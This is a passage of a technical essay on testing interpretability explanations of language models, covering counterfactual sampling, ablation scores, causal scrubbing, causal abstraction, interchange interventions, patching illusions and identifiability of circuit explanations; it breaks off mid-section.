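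Counterfactual claims are easier to test on a network than on a patient. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice with a single change. However, the software often picks each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities, so if the second run gives a different answer, the random draw may be the reason.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the two influences. In their version of a language model, each candidate $w$ gets its ordinary score plus a random number $U_w$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the highest total wins:

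$$y = \arg\max_w \big(\text{score}(w) + U_w\big).$$

This gives every candidate exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the rest is deterministic, so rerunning the model with the same numbers and one internal change shows what it would have written. If nobody saved the numbers, an algorithm can draw new ones compatible with the text the model produced. The procedure follows Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual: work out the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and run the system forward with those conditions held fixed.

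Whether suppression would have corrected a particular wrong answer depends on how the software turns a random number into an answer, and experiments that only count answers can't reveal that. Suppose the right letter has a 50% chance before suppression and a 95% chance after it, and that the software draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1. One program picks the right letter when $u < 0.5$ before suppression and when $u < 0.95$ after it. Another picks it when $u < 0.5$ before and when $u > 0.05$ after. Both programs produce the same percentages. If the model answered wrongly before suppression, $u$ was at least 0.5, so suppression would have corrected that answer with 90% probability under the first program and with certainty under the second.

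*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) notes that data alone cannot distinguish mechanisms that agree in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version mainly because it is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making. People who run their own models can do better by reading the sampling code and saving the random numbers.

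Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual guarantees "exceptionally difficult to obtain". That seems too pessimistic for a single answer when the weights, the prompt and the random numbers are all recorded. The description is more accurate for a claim such as "the model would have answered if it had judged the user to be honest", because nobody can say exactly which activations would change and which would stay the same.

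Even a definite result for one question wouldn't complete the explanation. Steering may push the refuse-and-redirect pattern below any level it reaches naturally, so a better comparison would set it to the level it has on the same question without the harmful statement. We would also want to know whether changing something else would have corrected the answer just as well.

### Reading, steering and using a concept

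Researchers often write that a model "encodes" or "represents" a concept. They may mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the next: that a probe can read the concept from the activations, that steering along some direction changes the related behaviour, or that the model itself uses the concept to produce its output.

Haiku shows that a model's answers can fail to reflect information that can be read from its internals. Even when its answers were close to random, its internal pattern for correct answers usually favoured the right option. Choosing answers from that pattern alone would have been far more accurate than using the model's own answers. The pattern still pushed the attention heads towards the right option, but other signals often outweighed it.

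A probe's success can also come from the probe itself. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned to predict randomly assigned labels, and others in which how easily a property could be read from a network did not correlate with how much the network used it. They propose intervening on the direction the probe found and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

Steering is an intervention, but it shows only that people can control a behaviour by pushing in a certain direction. The direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that plays little part in the model's normal computation. Ravfogel and colleagues held the random numbers fixed, compared texts before and after common interventions, and found many side effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender changed unrelated completions. To show that a direction corresponds to something the model uses,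 Joshi and colleagues would like to see it work on other kinds of text and affect little besides its target. Ideally, it would also combine with the model's other computations as the explanation predicts.

### How strongly researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 that covered the main methods but were not a formal sample. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, copied out 186 claims and assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. For methods, probing is on rung one, for example, and ablation, patching and steering are on rung two. For wording, "predicts" is on rung one, "mediates" is on rung two, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" are on rung three. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

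Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one rung in 76 cases, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", which suggests that there is no other. It was two rungs in the other 23, typically a probing result described with the word "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

The exact percentage is uncertain. Human checkers compared 43 of the claims with the original papers and found that 84% of the entries needed no correction. But when seven language models repeated the classification from the same instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus itself found 41.9% with a fixed prompt. The models' agreement about wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance, and they warn that even agreement could reflect shared biases from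 similar training data.

The figure also depends on the scoring rules, under which "may encode" counted as "encodes". It falls to 47% without the gaps that rested only on the word "the" or on conventional verbs. The scoring instructions put "encodes" on rung three, but a checklist for authors in the same paper classes "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has a gap of two rungs under the scoring instructions and no gap under the checklist.

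Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The study measures what a reader could take the words to mean, not what the authors meant or whether their experiments were sound. The difficulty Joshi and colleagues had with "encodes" is good evidence for their more modest conclusion that the field has no agreed vocabulary for the strength of a causal claim.

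### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Numbers leave less room for this kind of misunderstanding. Barez and colleagues define three scores for a set of components $S$ and a behaviour $B$. Let $M$ measure performance, such as accuracy, on the model's output $f_\theta(x)$, and let $x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}$ stand for a run on input $x$ in which reference values replace the activations of $S$. The set $\bar S$ contains everything outside $S$. Then

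$$\text{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x))\big]},$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}(S,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow \tilde h_{\bar S}]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x))\big]},$$

$$\text{Specificity}(S,B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'\in\mathcal{B}} |s(S,B')|}.$$

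Here $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}$ is the average over the behaviour's inputs, $s(S,B)$ is the average drop in performance when reference values replace $S$, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains the target behaviour and some control behaviours. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost without $S$, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains when only $S$ works normally. Specificity is the target's share of the total disturbance.

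Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about capital cities correctly. Ablating $S$ lowers this to 20%, and ablating everything except $S$ lowers it to 48%. Ablating $S$ also lowers the model's accuracy at addition from 90% to 80% and happens to raise its accuracy at spelling from 70% to 75%. The scores are

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \tfrac{20}{80} = 0.75, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \tfrac{48}{80} = 0.60, \qquad \text{Specificity} = \tfrac{60}{60+10+5} = 0.80 .$$

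So $S$ has a large effect on capital cities and little effect on the two controls, but it isn't enough on its own to fully produce the behaviour.

A component whose removal reduces a perfect model to guessing gets a necessity score of only 0.5 if every question has two options, because guessing still gets half of them right. Specificity depends on the choice of controls, and a researcher who tests few controls, or only distant ones, will get an inflated score. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency scores with those of randomly chosen components of the same size.

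For Haiku, we can treat the errors as the behaviour. Steering reduced the error rate from 51.9% to 7%. If we treat steering as a substitute for ablation, the necessity of refuse-and-redirect is $1 - 7/51.9$, or 0.87 again. A simple test of sufficiency would activate the pattern on the same questions without the harmful statement and check whether the errors appeared. They might not, because the pattern works together with harm-detecting patterns, which would have little to detect in a harmless prompt.

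All three scores are averages over interventions, so they belong on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" for a third-rung claim, that a given output would have been different without the component. Because the necessity score is an average, a component can score 0.75 and still make no difference to the particular output being explained.

### Two routes to the same answer

Redundancy causes a more serious problem for the necessity score. Suppose a network has two routes, P and Q, both active on every prompt. It answers correctly if either route works and fails if neither does.

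| Components $S$ | Accuracy without $S$ | Necessity | Accuracy with only $S$ | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Q | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| P and Q | 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A researcher who ablated one route at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring specificity doesn't help, because P's effect on the target is zero. P's specificity score is therefore zero if P affects any control behaviour, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it doesn't.

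Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have been enough to break it. If a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock counts as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) states more generally that when two separate sets of causes are each sufficient, no member of either set passes this "but-for" test.

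In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Backup heads in language models are similar, because they take over a job when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Mueller expects single ablations to find the first cause but miss the backup. That is right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, the output doesn't change and the ablation misses both.

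Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference. Mueller argues, however, that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the causes researchers miss would not be a random selection. This is a reply to the possible objection that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold.

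The thorough solution is to ablate every combination of components, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads alone. Mueller suggests searching step by step, using more varied inputs, and injecting activity into components as well as removing it. In the example above, switching on P while both routes are off would restore the right answer and show that P is a cause.

In the harmful-intent study, strengthening the harm-detecting pattern on the wrong option worked better than weakening it on the right one. Anthropic suggests that several harm-related patterns may be involved, which may explain the difference, since weakening one would leave the others in place. If so, ablation alone would have made a real cause look unimportant.

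Chains of causes can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting an effect that doesn't exist. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Both causal links are real, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Mueller therefore recommends treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects. Researchers generally have to test separately whether the first component affects the final output.

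### Three tests passed, one failed

Suppose removing a component damages a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its original activation repairs the damage. These three results don't establish that the component carries the instruction the probe detects, such as "add these". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test, which moves a head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carries the instruction to add, this should push the model towards adding.

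Quirke used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and simple prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. For each model and type of prompt, Quirke used a search to find five attention heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others.

In the clearest case, which involves Qwen and clock times, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest loss on any other type of prompt was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the most important head's original activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved this head's activations from a prompt about adding times into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer that adding would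 give rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same computation. The intervention also raised the scores of other candidates, including impossible answers, so it seems to have carried over the general context of the first prompt rather than the operation of adding.

In Quirke's main table, eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests while the model was reading the prompt, but all eight failed the fourth. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, some changed the output in the wrong direction, and others did no better than the controls. Restoring one Llama head reversed all the damage from removing it, yet its activation changed the log-probability in the new prompt by only 0.001.

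Quirke also tried the transfer method on internal states known to carry a task, because a test that nothing passes may be too hard. Adding one such state to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same state had no effect. In a tiny purpose-built model, a similar intervention overrode the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a suitable state to test. Neither check shows that the method would detect an instruction in a single attention head if one were there.

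The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 questions of each type. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that these models have a portable instruction to add. Such an instruction may be spread over many heads, or lie in components the study didn't test.

The results show that an explanation can rest on interventions and still claim too much. Removing a head, repairing the damage and moving the head's activation are all interventions, but they test different claims. The Qwen head clearly matters for clock times, mostly while the model is reading the prompt, but the results don't show that it triggers addition.

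## Testing whether an explanation matches the computation

Each of Quirke's tests checked one claim about one set of heads, but an explanation usually combines many claims about which parts of the network matter, what each part holds and where it gets its information. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablation is good at showing which components matter but much worse at showing what information they process. Two groups have developed tests that derive the interventions from the explanation, so researchers no longer pick them by hand.

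Suppose a network receives three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. A researcher believes that one internal part, P, holds $x + y$, and that the network adds $z$ afterwards. But P might instead hold $y + z$, and the network would produce the same outputs by adding $x$ afterwards.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation published in 2022, starts from a hypothesis with three components:

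- $G$, a graph of the network's computation, where each node is a calculation and each arrow runs from one calculation to another that uses its result;
- $I$, a graph of the proposed algorithm, drawn in the same way;
- $c$, a correspondence that pairs every node of $I$ with a node of $G$.

Every arrow in $I$ must also exist in $G$. The correspondence pairs P with "$x + y$" but doesn't specify how P's activations encode a 9 or a 3. Any part of $G$ without a partner in $I$ counts as unimportant to the behaviour.

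If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. P should be in an equivalent state for (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1), because the first two numbers add up to 9 in both. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input, such as (4, 5, 6), whose correct answer is 15.
2. For P, pick a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 9, such as (2, 7, 1). For the $z$ that the network adds at the end, pick a random input with 6 in third place.
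3. Go back a step and do the same for whatever feeds P. Its $x$ comes from a random input that starts with 2, and its $y$ from one with 7 in the middle. Since $z$ has no role in P under the hypothesis, anything that reaches P from $z$ comes from a random input.
4. Run the network on this mixture, record its error, and repeat with many other inputs.

If P holds $x + y$, the network still answers 15. If P instead holds $y + z$, it receives 7 plus a random number. The network then adds $x$, which is also random because the hypothesis treats it as irrelevant at that point. The answer might be 3 + 7 + 0 = 10.

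Researchers summarise the damage as the share of the loss recovered, where loss is a measure of prediction error:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss with the correct answers shuffled. The result can fall below zero or exceed 100, so it is not a true percentage.

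Redwood Research uses activations from other real inputs because a part can be unimportant to a task and still need to be in some normal state for the network to run. Setting the part to zero or to its average can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. It also removes any variation that the rest of the network relies on. An activation from a random input keeps the part's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current input.

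#### Brackets and induction heads

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a row of brackets balances. Earlier work had suggested that the decision depends mostly on three attention heads. Two check that the row starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
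|---|---|
| The three heads make these checks | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the remaining head gets its information | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

Scores fall as hypotheses become more specific, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to be wrong. A hypothesis can also score high despite a mistake that nobody could detect from the score alone. For example, a version that left out the check on the opening bracket still recovered 88%.

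The 72% score corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 a program would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving a 26% chance of balance, the true share in the data. The score looks high because 0% on the scale is a loss of 4.30, the result of shuffling the network's answers. That loss is so large because the network is extremely confident, so shuffling makes it confidently wrong. The developers still thought the explanation was meaningful, because scrubbing adds errors while keeping the network's confidence. They expected that just making the scrubbed network's predictions less confident would bring its loss below the constant program's.

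The results for induction heads were more surprising, since many researchers thought they already understood these heads. In a text about the Dursleys, "urs" is followed by "ley", and the model later has to continue another "urs". On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it. The induction head then finds "ley", the piece marked "urs", and copies it. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model. On its scale, 0% meant running the induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

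The standard account recovered 35%. When the researchers tested its parts separately, the claim about what the induction heads copy recovered 90%, the claim about how they recognise a match in the earlier text 79%, and the claim about what they search for only 51%. Allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the total to 62%, and letting the induction heads compare the last three pieces of text instead of one raised it to 76%. The researchers reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads untouched, but this made the hypothesis vaguer. They preferred a more specific version that recovered 86% and treated three of those heads as always attending to the current piece of text, which is nearly what they do.

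So the familiar story was roughly right about what the heads copy but seriously incomplete about how they choose it. It is hard to say how bad a score of 35% is. A few months later, one of the method's authors wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what such numbers meant. Another comment shows that Buck Shlegeris came to regard the negative results as the main contribution, because they helped persuade Redwood to stop doing interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Other researchers used scrubbing on toy models, sometimes with good results, but it never became standard.

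The harmful-intent study has no such score. Scrubbing its interference account would require resampling the unidentified remainder that interacts with refuse-and-redirect, which would probably lower the score.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing checks that the answer stays the same when it should, and the other test also checks that the answer changes in the right way when it should. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a low-level causal model $\mathcal{L}$ and the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model $\mathcal{H}$. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one. A map assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm and translates their values, so that a certain pattern of activations in P, for example, becomes the number 9.

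The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the order of two operations makes no difference. Someone can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm:

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(x).$$

Here $x$ is any input, $i$ is any intervention the analysis allows, $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions.

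Researchers use an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. They run the network on a base input, replace the activations of one part, P, with those from a source input, and give the matching variable in the algorithm its value from the source input. With (4, 5, 6) as the base and (1, 2, 3) as the source, the algorithm's $x + y$ changes from 9 to 3 and its output from 15 to 3 + 6 = 9. If P holds $x + y$, the network should also output 9.

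The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big],$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and $V$ is the algorithm's variable for $x + y$.

If P actually holds only $x$, and $y$ reaches the output by another route, the swap gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, not the predicted 9, and the hypothesis fails. But if P holds $y + z$, the swap gives 4 + (2 + 3) = 9, so the false hypothesis passes. This happens whenever the difference between the first and third numbers is the same in both inputs. With (1, 2, 7) as the source, the prediction is still 9 but the network answers 13. Researchers need many swaps because a false hypothesis can pass a single one by coincidence. Over random digits from 0 to 9, this one would pass only 6.7% of the time.

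An incomplete hypothesis can pass every time. If the network has memorised all 100 sums of two digits instead of learning to add, P still holds the right number for every pair of digits, so "P holds $x + y$" is true for these inputs and the accuracy is 100%. But the hypothesis doesn't cover how P gets its value, and someone who inferred that the network can add would wrongly expect a correct sum when $x$ is 12.

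#### Parts that are not single neurons

A variable is often spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $(x+y) + 2z$, another holds $(x+y) - 2z$, and the network outputs three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, which equals $x + y + z$. For the base (4, 5, 6) these neurons hold 21 and −3, and for the source (1, 2, 3) they hold 9 and −3. Swapping in the source value of the first neuron alone gives 6, and swapping in that of the second alone gives 15, while the predicted output is 9. The average of the two neurons is $x + y$. Replacing the base's average with the source's and keeping the base's difference gives neuron values of 15 and −9, and the network then outputs 9.

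*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. A computer can search for the right directions by adjusting them until swaps produce the predicted outputs. This partly solves a problem described in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. When researchers had to choose by hand which parts to match with which variables, a bad choice could make them miss a real structure. *Interpretability at Scale* used the approach on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as it judged whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers found that Alpaca solved the task with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

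Interchange accuracy has since become a common measure. The 2025 benchmark *MIB*, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, used it to compare methods of locating variables in language models. Searching for directions in this way worked best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

### How false explanations pass

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) equates 100% interchange accuracy with exact abstraction and a lower score with approximate abstraction. When the algorithm has several internal variables, however, 100% accuracy doesn't guarantee exact abstraction, because the definition requires all the variables to match, while interchange accuracy compares only outputs. If a researcher added a variable for "whether $x$ is prime" to the adding algorithm, gave it no effect on the output, and paired it with a part of the network that also has no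 effect, every swap would pass.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each practical test accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that every part of the network is important and every detail of its activations is meaningful permits no replacements. The scrubbed network is then identical to the original, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it explains nothing. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis ruled out.

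Averaging can also hide errors in an explanation. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built small programs whose workings they knew and tested true and false descriptions of them. Causal scrubbing did well on a program that added four digits, giving a perfect score to the true order of addition and worse scores to orders with more wrong steps.

Causal scrubbing failed to reject a false hypothesis about a program that added a list of numbers and then mistakenly added 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis was that the program ignored it. This hypothesis allows scrubbing to replace the last number at random. In half of the cases, the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, a −1 becomes 1 and the error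 grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would have exposed the problem.

A comment on that study suggests treating the scrubbed loss as one demanding prediction of the hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to true predictions, so passing the test is limited evidence for the hypothesis. A clear failure is harder to dismiss, because anyone who believes the hypothesis should have expected the replacements to be harmless.

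### Patching through a dormant pathway

Searching for directions by computer creates a subtler risk, that the search will find a way to control the output which the network itself never uses. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest case is a network with three neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output:

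$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

Only $h_3$ affects the output. The neuron $h_1$ contains $x$, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. The neuron $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

We now patch along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, with 4 as the base input and 10 as the source. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because $h_1$ differs by 6. The patch splits that difference evenly between the two neurons, so $h_1$ becomes 7 and $h_2$ becomes 3. The output is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, which is what we would expect if we had found where the network stores $x$. But the patch left $h_3$ unchanged. It changed the output by using the difference in $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the normally dormant $h_2$.

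Makelov and his colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Patching a direction they had found by search in one MLP layer strongly affected which name the model predicted, but patching the whole layer did not. To detect such cases, they remove the component of the direction that can't affect later layers, then patch along what remains. In the three-neuron network this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

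In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations meet it, and that the illusions in real models came from the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions. This seems partly right. A direction can include a component that later layers ignore and still contain the information that the network uses, so such a component doesn't prove that an explanation is false. But the three-neuron example still shows that an explanation can be wrong even when the output matches its prediction perfectly.

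Later work has moved towards checking whether the network could naturally produce the patched activations. In 2025 Satchel Grant and colleagues reported that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless because nothing downstream responds to them, but others switch on dormant pathways, as in the three-neuron network. They proposed adding a penalty to the search to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. This helps most when researchers want to know what a network normally does. The dormant pathways may also matter to someone studying what an attacker could make it do.

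### Scores that depend on the ablation

Many researchers test a circuit more simply, by ablating everything outside it, as in Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score. In the best-known example, Kevin Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 26 attention heads that they described in 2022 for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 Small. The full model scored the right name an average of 3.56 points higher than the other name, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 points of that, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance.

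In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that scores of this kind can change a great deal with details that seem unimportant, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and what they put in place of the original activations. Suppose that, on the kind of prompt being tested, a circuit contributes 1 point to the right answer and a component outside it always contributes 2. Setting that component to zero leaves 1 point out of 3, so the circuit scores 33%. Setting it to its average over the same kind of prompt leaves all 3 points, so the circuit scores 100%. If the average comes from unrelated texts, where the component contributes 0.5, the same circuit scores 50%.

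Miller and his colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If researchers replace the outside components with averages from other sentences about people giving things to each other, the rest of the model can still supply the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. If they use zeros instead, the circuit may have to supply that information as well as choose the name. Both choices are acceptable, but they test different explanations, so "87% faithful" is incomplete without a description of the ablation.

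Causal scrubbing settles many of these choices, but not all. Redwood tested the claim that one head in the bracket model looks for brackets that close too early. The hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss when the researchers took each position's whole input to that head from a single random row of brackets, and 84% when they split this input into four pieces and took each from a different row. Splitting the input made the hypothesis more specific, which should have made it harder to satisfy. Mixing the pieces apparently obscured signals that the hypothesis had missed, and the researchers didn't regard the improvement as legitimate.

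Researchers can judge an explanation by several separate tests instead of a single score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits, checking whether each preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts. Circuits deliberately built into a model did well, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. More than one circuit can pass all three tests for the same behaviour.

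### Maps that can match anything

The most fundamental objection to causal abstraction is that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), under assumptions they consider reasonable. Most researchers use linear maps, looking for variables along directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

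It's easiest to see why with an untrained version of the adding network, whose weights are random. It can't add, but if its activations are different for different inputs, they identify the input. With three digits there are only 1,000 possible inputs, so a sufficiently complicated map can match activations to the input (4, 5, 6), look up that $x + y$ is 9, and label the activations as representing 9. When a swap should change this to 3, the map only has to find an internal state that the later layers turn into the required output. The proof therefore also requires that those layers can produce every possible output. The resulting accuracy is perfect even though the map has done all the addition.

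Sutter and his colleagues also did this in practice. They took language models with random weights, which could not complete the Mary and John sentences, and trained flexible nonlinear maps between the models and an algorithm that solves the task. The maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100%.

High accuracy on interchange interventions is still evidence about the network, but only if the map is limited. Researchers disagree about what the limit should be.

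**Linear maps.** In Geiger and his colleagues' search for directions, the map can only rotate the activations and read off some of the coordinates. It can't look anything up in a table, so most of the computation has to happen in the network. The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter and his colleagues accept that the restriction makes the test informative, but point out that what the test shows then depends on this hypothesis, which may not always hold. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues described small recurrent networks that marked a symbol's place in a sequence by the size of an activation rather than by its direction. A strictly linear test could miss such a variable. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either, since the direction in the three-neuron example is linear.

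**Simple maps.** Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise complexity. Sutter and his colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. This is the dilemma their paper's title refers to.

**Maps that generalise.** Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about what a network computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. We could learn nothing about the input (12, 5, 6) from a table of 1,000 fingerprints, but a map based on a real variable might still work there. I think requiring maps to generalise is the most promising restriction for safety work, where people usually care about inputs that nobody has tested. Someone still has to decide how different the new inputs should be.

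Causal scrubbing can have the same problem, even though it only pairs nodes and doesn't fit a map between their values. Redwood allows researchers to rewrite the network's graph in any way that preserves its outputs, so someone could insert a complicated transformation followed by its inverse and treat the state between them as part of the network. The description of $G$ would then allow the same freedom as a fitted map.

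Whatever restriction researchers choose, they can repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores nearly as well as the trained network, most of the accuracy comes from the map. A much lower score shows that the map relies on something the network learned in training, though that may not be the algorithm in the hypothesis.

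## When several explanations pass the same tests

Restricting the map rules out some false matches, but more than one explanation can still survive. Suppose a network receives two digits, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when they differ, a function known as XOR. It might work in either of these ways:

- Check that at least one digit is 1, and check that they are not both 1. Output 1 if both checks succeed.
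- Check for "A without B", and check for "B without A". Output 1 if either check succeeds.

The two descriptions give the same output for all four possible inputs, so the outputs alone can't show which is right. But they describe the inside of the network differently. Under the first description, the checks give the same results for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which digit was the 1. Under the second, they give the same results for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

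In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data, together with the modelling assumptions, single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to interpretability. An explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. Explanations that the criteria cannot separate form an equivalence class. For a set of tests $T$, two explanations are equivalent if every test gives both the same result:

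$$E_1 \sim_T E_2 \iff t(E_1) = t(E_2) \ \text{ for every } t \in T .$$

Which explanations count as equivalent depends on the tests used. Someone who can only compare outputs can't tell the two XOR descriptions apart, but a researcher who can intervene on the network may be able to.

Some equivalence classes are harmless. If we shuffle the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and rearrange its weights to match, the weights look very different, but the autoencoder computes the same function from the same features, so we don't need to know which order is the true one. An equivalence class becomes a problem when its members imply different answers to a question we care about.

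### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested the two strategies they think researchers mostly follow.

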